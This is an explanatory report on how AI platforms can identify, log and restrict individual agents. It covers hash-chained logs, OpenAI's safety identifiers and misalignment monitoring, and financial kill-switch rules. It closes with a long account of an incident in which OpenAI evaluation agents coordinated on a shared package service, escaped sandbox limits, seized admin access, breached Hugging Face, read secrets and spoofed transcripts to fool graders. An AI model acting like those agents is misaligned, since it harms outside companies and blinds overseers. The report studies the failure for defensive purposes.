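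Using this to find a single faulty agent has some problems. An agent's identifier in AGTP is the hash of a document that describes it, so 30 copies started from the same document would have the same identifier. The shop would need to write a separate document for each copy. The original May 2026 version also does not define how one platform should look up records held by another. Under that version, anyone checking the records should treat every break in a chain as evidence of forgery or omission. Zhao is more careful about gaps. In one of his examples, a firm loses an hour of authorisation records while moving its data to new storage, and he concludes that it would be wrong to report the agent for acting without permission.

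Hood's document is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official approval. Hood, who works at the software company Nomotic, proposed it alone. No IETF group had adopted it when version 02 came out on 1 June 2026, and that version expires on 3 December. An IETF working group did adopt *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and replaced it with the agent identity draft that Zhao discusses, which is also still a work in progress.

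Even a perfect hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since a certain point, not that they were true to begin with. If a fault in S-4's software had caused it to log "refund €4.80" while sending "refund €480", the false entry would pass every check. So would entries forged by an attacker who had stolen an agent's signing key. Hood acknowledges that the chain offers no protection against a stolen key and relies on someone revoking the agent's identity.

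A hash chain also cannot show that a log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can tell the histories apart. Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28. The hash chain could be expected to miss them, since the false entries were already there when the hashes were computed. The outside log's result is more informative, but 28 cases are too few to show that it would always work.

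In the refund example, the payment company's log plays this role. Neither S-4 nor R-17 can write to it, so the €480 would remain on record there whatever the agents' logs showed. The same problem arises in a real incident described later, in which agents altered their own transcripts.

### Sampling and retention

Recording every action takes a lot of storage and exposes users' private information, so platforms may prefer to log only a sample. If a platform records each action with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of *k* harmful actions is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a sampling rate of 10%, the platform has a 90% chance of missing a single harmful refund, a 35% chance of missing all of ten, and almost no chance of missing all of a hundred. Sampling can therefore be enough to notice an agent that keeps doing harm, but it is a poor way to investigate a single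 serious action.

Sampling is worse still for tracing. The refund trace needs four entries, and if each log samples independently at 10%, the chance of having all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Even at 90%, the chance is only about 66%. The shop and the payment company would do better to sample whole tasks. If they all recorded every entry for tasks whose number ended in 0, they would have the complete trace for about one task in ten, with the same amount of storage. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions another option, recording only actions above a certain level of significance. The shop could log every refund, for example, but it would also need to keep the messages that led to each refund, and these may not look significant at the time.

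Platforms also have to decide how long to keep logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed period, and longer if an investigation needs them or the agent does risky work, such as making financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. If the shop kept its logs for 30 days and its accountant found the €480 refund after six weeks, the payment company's entry might be the only one left. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores no data by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

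*Visibility into AI Agents* gives another reason to keep an agent's logs after it has finished. A user may start a new agent with the same instructions and memory, and an investigator may need to read both agents' logs to see that the new agent continued the first one's work.

Keeping logs for longer also means keeping more personal data. *aiAuthZ* offers a compromise that erases the contents of old entries but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision. The chain still passes its checks because the hashes don't depend on the stored contents. For the shop, this might preserve the fact that R-17 had permission to make a refund that afternoon, but it would erase the text of Dana's request and of message 31, which is the evidence that the mistake was S-4's.

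## What do platforms do when they can or cannot tell users apart?

The online shop could pause S-4 alone because it had labelled its own agents and kept their logs. A company that supplies AI models to thousands of businesses usually has less information. It receives requests under each business's account, and whether it can restrict anything smaller than the account depends on what information the business includes in those requests.

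OpenAI uses automated systems to look for suspicious activity when customers' software sends requests to its models through an API. These checks apply to models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer can attach a label called a safety identifier to each request, to show which of its users the request is for. If the customer doesn't do this and the suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation. If the customer does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

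Suppose the file-storage customer runs its 1,000 agents on one of these models, and one of Maria's 20 agents starts probing other companies' servers for weaknesses. Without safety identifiers, all 50 employees may lose access. If each employee has an identifier, Maria and her 20 agents may lose access while the other 980 agents keep working.

### How the safety identifier works

OpenAI introduced the identifier with GPT-5 in August 2025, when its main concern was biological weapons. The model's system card, which describes its capabilities and safeguards, gives the reason: when a request seeks harmful biological information, OpenAI can find it hard to tell whether the customer is responsible or one of the customer's users is acting without the customer's knowledge. The new field replaced an earlier one called `user`, which OpenAI says had the same purpose.

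Making an identifier takes little work. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing each user's username or email address, which gives the same string every time. The customer's software sends this string with each request in a field called `safety_identifier`, so OpenAI can see that 200 requests came from one person without learning who it is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID, which is useful only until the session ends. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so if a customer labels its text requests but not its image requests, OpenAI can trace the images only to the customer.

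The response also depends on what kind of harm OpenAI suspects:

| What OpenAI detects | What it may do | Who loses access | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious cyber activity, without identifiers | Revoke access and return a `cyber_policy` error | The organisation | After seven days, or sooner through support |
| Suspicious cyber activity, with identifiers | Revoke access after human review and warnings | One user | After seven days, or sooner through support |
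| A high-confidence violation on GPT-5, with identifiers | Block the user and return an `identifier blocked` error | One user | OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier |
| Repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 | Return an error and email a warning, then stop access if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days | The organisation | Not specified |

The two GPT-5 rows come from separate rules that OpenAI currently applies to risky biological and chemical activity. Under these rules, blocking one user is in one way harsher than closing a customer's whole account. If OpenAI blocks Maria's identifier by mistake, she has no way to get it unblocked. Her employer could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks customers to prevent blocked users from returning under new accounts. If OpenAI permanently closes a customer's whole account, the customer can at least request a review,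 although OpenAI doesn't guarantee that this will restore the account.

OpenAI warns that a customer that uses identifiers can still lose all its access after repeated violations. This gives the customer a reason to deal with harmful users itself, but enough bad users, or one who keeps returning, could eventually cause everyone else to lose access. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. In the GPT-5 system card, however, it reserves the right to revoke a customer's access if the customer chooses not to use identifiers and OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information.

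OpenAI adds checks on individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, and may return an error partway through a response. If suspicious activity continues, it can still restrict a user or the whole organisation. These customers may therefore lose a single request before OpenAI restricts anyone's access.

A wide response can also be mild. If an account has recently made many requests that seem risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request the account makes to certain GPT-5.6 models, even those that have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. Innocent users on the account wait longer for answers but can keep working. The ladder of scopes counts the agents that a response affects, so this delay and a complete suspension would rank equally on it.

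These are all rules about what OpenAI may do, and they come with no figures on how often it has restricted a user or an organisation, or how many innocent people lost access. OpenAI does warn that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

### A user is not an agent

The safety identifier refers to an end user, not an agent instance. That suits the problem OpenAI designed it for, which is a person misusing a model. If Maria is directing the attack on the other companies' servers, OpenAI should restrict her, because stopping one agent would leave her with 19 more. But if she asked for something harmless and one agent malfunctioned, restricting her would also stop 19 agents that did nothing wrong.

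Her employer could probably send a different safety identifier for each agent, since the field accepts any string. But OpenAI asks for a string that identifies each user, and with one identifier per agent, a malicious employee would get a new one by starting another agent. OpenAI would need separate labels for the user and the instance to respond well in both cases.

### Stopping one conversation

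A second OpenAI system comes closer to singling out an agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes automated checks on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it takes consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. When these checks find a possible problem, OpenAI can stop that conversation and return the error code `misalignment_policy_violation`. A conversation is close to what Chan and colleagues call an instance, so stopping one could halt one of Maria's agents and leave the other 19 running.

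OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if it can tell which requests belong to it. An agent may send hundreds of requests during a task. OpenAI can recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation, and block it, if, for example, the customer uses a lasting connection or has the model's reasoning carried over from one request to the next. If the customer uses no such method, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send an alert, but it doesn't automatically stop the conversation. OpenAI might therefore stop one customer's faulty agent but only send an alert about an identical agent run by another customer. Requests through an older interface, Chat Completions, aren't covered at all.

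The alerts go to the customer, which then has to find the agent. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields, including the time, the model, the category of concern and the identifiers of the request and response. None of them identifies a user or an agent. If the file-storage customer receives an alert about "potentially unintended destructive activity", it can search its own activity log for the request identifier. It can trace the request to agent 0417 if the log shows which instance made each request. Otherwise, the alert identifies only the API project, which might contain all 1,000 agents.

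The `request_paused` field is "true" when OpenAI has successfully registered a block. OpenAI cautions that this value doesn't confirm that the response stopped, and that the block doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. The monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so a deletion may be complete before the check finds it. In many agents, the customer's own software carries out the commands that the model writes, and it may still be running an earlier command after OpenAI has blocked the next request. OpenAI therefore tells customers to stop sending out further actions from the conversation, keep the relevant records and review any changes the agent has made. It adds that the alerts don't provide a complete audit history.

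An alert doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. In ChatGPT, a user who reviews the findings and considers the agent's actions safe can sometimes let it continue. But according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, which covers the system as applied to the company's Astra models, a customer can't resume a conversation that the system has stopped in the API. If the alarm was false, the customer loses one conversation, which is much less than losing an organisation's access but could still be many hours of an agent's work.

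OpenAI's *Safety*, another part of the API reference, describes a separate record called a safety case. It contains an `entity_identifier` and a notice of either a warning or a deactivation. Customers probably learn from this record that OpenAI has acted against one of their users, since OpenAI elsewhere mentions warning and deactivation notices for safety identifiers. If so, a customer may receive one message about a suspicious user and another about a suspicious request, and have to work out whether both concern the same agent.

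In both systems, OpenAI can target its response only as narrowly as its most specific reliable label allows. If it can identify only the account, it can restrict the organisation. If it also has a safety identifier, it can restrict a single user, and if it can recognise the conversation, it can stop that conversation. OpenAI can still choose a broader response when a narrower one is possible.

### What other AI companies offer

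Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar field but makes a weaker commitment. Its API accepts a `user_id` of up to 512 characters, which should be a hash or another string that doesn't reveal the user's identity. Anthropic says only that it may use this to help detect abuse. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says that sending user IDs is optional and that they let the company pinpoint violations more precisely. Anthropic doesn't promise to restrict only the user it has pinpointed, and it warns customers that it may suspend or terminate their access if they break its terms.

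Anthropic suggests that customers store an ID with each API call so that they can find a specific violation later, and that they warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. A customer that does this can act against only the offending users, without Anthropic's help. It may also be able to stop a single agent, because it can see which of its agents made the call.

Google's published steps apply to the developer's access. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API, the company may contact the developer, limit or temporarily suspend the developer's use of the API, and, for serious violations, permanently close the developer's access to the API and other Google services. On Vertex AI, its business platform, Google Cloud may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and the customer may lose access to Vertex AI or to Google Cloud services if the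 abuse is recurring or severe. A business that also keeps its website and databases on Google Cloud could therefore lose systems unrelated to AI. Google may act more narrowly in practice, but it has published no rule that customers can rely on.

Many businesses reach these models through an intermediary, which has to pass the user's identifier on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that takes one identifier from the customer and forwards it in the appropriate field for models from OpenAI and Anthropic and models served by Meta. It lists no equivalent for Google. Vercel tells customers that when a provider flags a user, the action will target that user's identifier instead of all the customer's traffic, though Anthropic itself does not promise this much.

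An intermediary can also make a label less precise. For one type of request, Vercel cuts off identifiers after 64 characters. A SHA-256 hash, usually written as 64 characters, would arrive intact. But if a company put the same 64-character code in front of every user's hash, Vercel would cut off the hashes and the provider would see a single user. Blocking that identifier would then block the whole company.

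### When many people share one internet address

AI companies' rules show what the companies may do with a coarse label, but not the side effects, which are better studied for IP addresses. Websites often limit or block traffic by IP address, assuming that each address belongs to one user or household. But there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type, IPv4, and internet providers ran short of new ones in the early 2010s. Many providers now use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

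In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, measured how websites treat these shared addresses. Nothing in a web request shows whether its address is shared, so they first needed a way to identify shared addresses. They collected over 200,000 addresses that they could identify as CGNAT from public network data, along with 180,000 used by VPNs and other proxies and nearly 900,000 that weren't shared on a large scale. They then trained a machine-learning model to tell the three groups apart by their traffic. The variety of the traffic was more revealing than its volume, because thousands of people behind one address use many kinds of software to visit many unrelated sites. The model was 98% accurate on addresses kept out of its training.

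Cloudflare's customers limited the rate of requests from CGNAT addresses, which many users share, three times as often as from other addresses. Yet CGNAT addresses had similar or lower rates of apparent bot traffic. Cloudflare scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot. For the median CGNAT address, 4.8% of requests appeared to come from bots, compared with 4.7% for the median non-CGNAT address. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some unshared addresses carried almost only bot traffic.

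Giotsas and Fayed think the likely explanation is that many people's requests add up. Suppose a website allows each address 60 requests a minute. If 500 households share an address and each makes three requests a minute, they make 1,500 in total, and the website restricts them all even though none has done anything unusual. For the same reason, an AI platform that set a fixed limit for each account, however many agents the account had, would restrict large customers more often.

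Internet providers in Africa and parts of Asia have fewer addresses per user and depend more on CGNAT, so their customers are more likely to be restricted for something a stranger did. But the study counts addresses, not people, so it doesn't measure how many innocent users the limits slowed down or how many of the limits were justified by someone's bad behaviour. It also concerns limits on the rate of requests, which are milder than a block.

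Cloudflare can't tell apart the people who share an address, but it can allow for their presence. It already uses the model to improve its own security products, and it is working with customers on how they might adjust their protections. An AI platform could do something similar. If it knew that 1,000 agents used one key, it might slow the account down and call the operator before suspending the account. If the operator hadn't given the number, the platform could try to estimate it from the variety of the traffic, though 1,000 copies of the same agent would look much more alike than 1,000 strangers' computers.

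### Cancelling a faulty algorithm's orders

European financial law requires some companies to be able to tell sources apart. Investment firms use algorithms to send orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues, and a faulty algorithm can send thousands of bad orders before anyone notices. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the controls these firms need. *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses.

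Under the article, the firm must be able to cancel orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. To do this, it must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. The UK's copy of the article has the same wording as the EU version, which has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

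Suppose a firm has ten algorithms, each with 500 orders waiting, and one of them starts offering shares at a tenth of their price. If the firm knows which algorithm sent each order, it can cancel those 500 orders and leave the other 4,500 in place. Otherwise, it has to cancel all 5,000 or go through them one by one while other traders accept the bad offers. Cancelling doesn't undo trades that someone has already accepted, just as stopping an agent doesn't undo deletions it has already completed.

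In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, said that firms don't have to connect all their systems through one piece of software, but that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders "or any subset of them" immediately. It also wants gradual procedures that limit the risk of disorder in the market, since withdrawing many orders at once can itself do harm.

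The regulation also covers a financial version of the shared credential. Some firms let clients trade under the firm's own trading code, so the clients' orders carry the firm's label. Clients can keep sharing the code, but Article 21 requires the firm to have systems that can monitor each client's orders separately and, in certain cases, automatically block or cancel an individual's orders.

The trading venue uses coarser labels. A related regulation, FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, requires a venue to be able to cancel the unexecuted orders of a member firm, or of a client given direct access by a member. The venue can do this when the firm or client asks because of a technical inability to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The firm can stop a single algorithm, while the venue's backup affects more orders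 but still works if the firm's own systems have failed.

Article 12 requires firms to have certain capabilities but does not require them to limit their response to the faulty algorithm, so a firm that cancels every order to stop one algorithm still complies. The article also does not show how often firms cancel only the faulty algorithm's orders. An algorithm is closer to an agent build than to an agent instance, because a firm running two copies of one algorithm could know which algorithm sent an order without knowing which copy did.

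AI platforms could divide the work in a similar way. The file-storage customer is in the best position to stop agent 0417, because it starts the agents and can label each one. OpenAI could keep the power to restrict Maria or the whole company if the customer fails to act. But OpenAI currently only recommends that its customers identify their users, whereas an investment firm is legally required to know where each of its orders came from.

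## What did the logs show when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In the first half of 2026, many agents on OpenAI's research systems shared one credential for an internal service. In July, about 700 agents from those systems took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left the agents running after its first alert in June, and it eventually shut down a whole family of models.

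OpenAI and an outside team each published a detailed account on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the events and the company's response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They did not check OpenAI's claims about its response, so the timeline of that response relies on OpenAI's own account.

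### A message board on the package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. By design, many of the jobs in which OpenAI trains and tests its models used the same credential for this service.

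In May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them write to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything.

ExploitGym gave agents a strong reason to use a board like this. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on a hopeless task looked for ways to cheat, and other agents suggested some. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Agents ran commands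 on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Like the shared key in the file-storage example, the credential could show that a message came from a research workload, but not which one. OpenAI had detailed activity logs, since each agent's transcript recorded its actions and reasoning. The package service held the messages. Neither report mentions an identifier linking each message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and the outside investigators had to work out the links themselves.

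### From one evaluation to a family of models

The table follows OpenAI's account of its response.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Scope of response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Linked an alert to one ExploitGym evaluation and left it running | None |
| 5 July | Took the package service offline and revoked agents' credentials | Every workload that relied on the service |
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | One evaluation's current runs |
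| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym everywhere and, at first, denied all outbound network access from the research environment | One evaluation, plus network access for every workload in the environment |
| By 23 July | Shut down all workloads using the research model's family | A family of models |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and for models derived from it | The model and its derivatives |
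| 29 July | Shut down one more version from the same family | One version that the earlier shutdown had missed |

The June alert came from a monitoring tool that detected signs of scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They kept using it until the service failed under their heavy activity late on 4 July.

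Responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline and the next day brought up a rebuilt version without the shared credential for new workloads. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days before the service went offline, so their finding apparently had not reached the people deciding what to fix.

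The first agents in the outside investigators' dataset started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Within 20 hours, some of them were exchanging messages through the rebuilt service. The agent that later started the main board noted that it could browse the service without signing in. Removing the shared credential had blocked one way to get administrator access, but it had not given each agent its own credential.

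The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board suddenly stopped, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI hadn't yet connected its agents to the attack, so the shutdowns on 12 July were probably not a response to it.

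OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. It made precise repairs, removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 repositories that they had used for messages, but it also blocked the evaluation everywhere.

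Restricting a model also requires knowing where all its copies are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family by 23 July, but six days later it found another version that had seen little use. A list of every version of a model and every workload running it is also a kind of identifier system, and OpenAI's was incomplete.

### Tracing messages to their authors

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI but took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information from their report. Their main sources were a copy of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching.

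OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check how complete the set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Its larger check then suggested that the set held only about 30% of the activity.

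OpenAI next searched for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location on the package service. It found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. This search was much simpler than the first but found far more of the agents involved. Many agents had posted on the board without leaving any of the signs OpenAI had originally looked for.

The investigators then drew another 100 messages, from 7 to 13 July. They identified the agent and the exact action for 93, identified only the agent for six, and could not trace one. (Their table lists seven messages for which only the agent was identified, which brings the total to 101.) Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

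The sample fits this conclusion but can't show how far above 95% the share was. If the dataset covered the writers of exactly 95% of messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message less than 4% of the time. If it covered 97%, this would happen about one time in five. Both calculations assume that the AI agents matched the messages correctly.

The agents' transcripts were sometimes incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended too early. In other cases, a sandbox was reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory and the matching part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending. An identifier that stayed the same through a reset would have linked the agent to these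 messages, if the package service had recorded it with each one.

The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and used them to address one another. The investigators at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent, but tracing the messages persuaded them that it usually did. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. The signatures could link messages from the same sender, but couldn't identify which of OpenAI's runs had sent them.

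### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, such as by checking its computer's clock, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. Often an agent could learn the time only because it had reached the internet without permission.

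To test the method, the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from the known times on either side. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times. Where there were few, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours.

The reconstructed times were accurate enough to show how an attack developed over several days, but they would not have been enough for the refund example, where the order of two events one second apart determined which agent was at fault. Logging the time of each action would have taken OpenAI far less work than reconstructing it afterwards.

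### Transcripts that the agents altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the transcript showed a false result for a command or showed a different command from the one that had run. The agents did this to mislead the scoring software, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent said it had altered its transcript to deceive people.

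All the spoofing the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot. Agents had to prepare it through actions that stayed visible in their transcripts, and none seems to have rewritten an earlier part of a transcript by 13 July. But the search missed some spoofing that the investigators knew about from other evidence, and better spoofing would be harder to find, so the 7% is best read as a rough minimum.

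OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the company means different logs. Neither report settles this, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the spoofing, because it can't detect entries that were false from the start. The message board was a separate record to compare the transcripts with, but it wasn't secure from the agents either. Agents had administrator access to the package service by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. They consider significant changes unlikely, but had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

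Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's work but could not rule them out. They also caught ordinary mistakes, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data. In a future investigation, a model from another company could repeat part of the tracing as a check.

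### Did missing identifiers force the wide response?

The reports contain only limited evidence that OpenAI had to shut down so much because it couldn't tell its agents apart. They contain no account of responders trying to stop particular agents and failing.

On 27 June, responders knew which evaluation the suspicious activity came from. That gave them enough information to respond fairly locally, by stopping that evaluation and leaving OpenAI's other work running, but they decided not to use it.

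Missing identifiers may have mattered more on 5 July, because revoking the shared credential affected every workload that used it. But agents had taken over the package service and created ways to get back in, so OpenAI would have had to take the service offline for repairs even if it had known which agents were responsible.

By 20 July, it was too late to stop the agents that had led the attack, because the main coordinators had ended their runs eight days earlier. Identifiers would have helped OpenAI find their transcripts, but the response had to prevent new agents from doing the same thing.

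There was good reason to expect new agents to do the same, as they had after OpenAI wiped the first board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents were using the original board. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Of 533 agents that had been on the new board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. If OpenAI had stopped only the 700 attackers, the agents it started to replace them could have had the same tendencies.

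The model was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If there were 20,000 or more, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. This suggests that the circumstances mattered too, especially the unsolvable tasks and the long time that some agents had to work on them. It doesn't show that the rest were safe, since most may never have found the board. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT.

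OpenAI's response is consistent with this. It shut down the research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still in use during the outside investigation, even though agents running on it had joined the attack. OpenAI doesn't say why it treated the two models differently. A plausible reason is that the research model had driven most of the attack, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards that were missing from the evaluation. If so, OpenAI was restricting all use of the research model, but only the use of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards.

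On 19 July, agents running on a third model, also an internal one, found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package service and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the research model alone would not have stopped them, so OpenAI also had to remove what its agents had left behind.

The evidence favours a wide response from 20 July onwards, with or without agent identifiers. The research model was likely to cause more harm, and OpenAI did not yet know the extent of the damage. The response also caused relatively little disruption, because OpenAI was stopping research and reports no effect on its products or customers' data. The same decision would be much harder for a platform on which the other 94% of agents were working for customers. That platform might need to identify the circumstances that made agents dangerous and restrict only the agents in those circumstances.

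### The warnings in May and June

The strongest case for a narrower response comes from the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report imposing any restriction as a result. The alert that staff traced to ExploitGym came a month later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The article relies on OpenAI's own report, so it isn't independent confirmation, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

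If OpenAI had paused ExploitGym on 27 June until staff understood the message board, it would probably have prevented the July attack, which agents working on ExploitGym carried out. OpenAI would have lost the use of one evaluation for a few weeks. Instead, the company waited 22 days before it began stopping the evaluation, and then had to restrict far more.

This comparison benefits from hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff receive, or how often they turn out to be harmless. The first messages in May also came from agents in ordinary training runs, so the same behaviour might have caused trouble elsewhere even without ExploitGym. Still, stopping the evaluation in June didn't require knowing which agent was responsible.

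None of the agents alerted a person, although the investigators found between three and six that had considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't part of its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Giving agents a simple way to report one another might have led to an earlier warning, but many of the agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions and joined it anyway.

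### Tools to stop part of the work

In its August report, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. It also planned to expand its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI claims, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert shows that a warning is not enough if staff let the activity continue, so OpenAI has added a rule that staff should pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

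The halt tools match several steps OpenAI took in July. Halting by task would let responders stop ExploitGym everywhere at once. Halting by agent type might let them stop every agent running on the research model, if OpenAI's list of the model's versions was complete. OpenAI doesn't mention a way to pick out one agent instance, although staff who receive an alert can end the experiment it concerns.

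None of these categories matches the group that mattered most in July, the agents that had found the message board. They had many different tasks and ran on two models, and most agents with the same tasks or models never joined them. To stop only this group, OpenAI would have needed to find out which agents had read or written messages there. It did almost exactly this for the investigators in August, by searching the transcripts for the board's location. If OpenAI could run the same search while agents were working, it could pause those that had used the board and leave the others running. The reports don't say whether that was possible in July. Stopping only this group then would also have required the responders who knew about the board in June to recognise its importance and pass on what they knew.

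## How accurately can the agent at fault be found from a log?

The shop could trace its €480 refund to agent S-4 because the amount S-4 received didn't match the amount it passed on. Most failures leave less obvious evidence. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

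Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step made a job fail. Researchers test AI models on it with logs of failed jobs for which experts have already identified both.

### The decisive error

The usual target is the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out this definition, and most later work has kept it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as follows, with the notation slightly simplified. A trace τ is a list of steps, and each step consists of the agent that acted and what it did. Z(τ) is 1 if the job failed and 0 if it succeeded. τ(*i*) is the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i* and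 let the agents continue from there. Then

decisive step = min { *i* : Z(τ(*i*)) = 0 }

and the agent at fault is the one that acted at that step.

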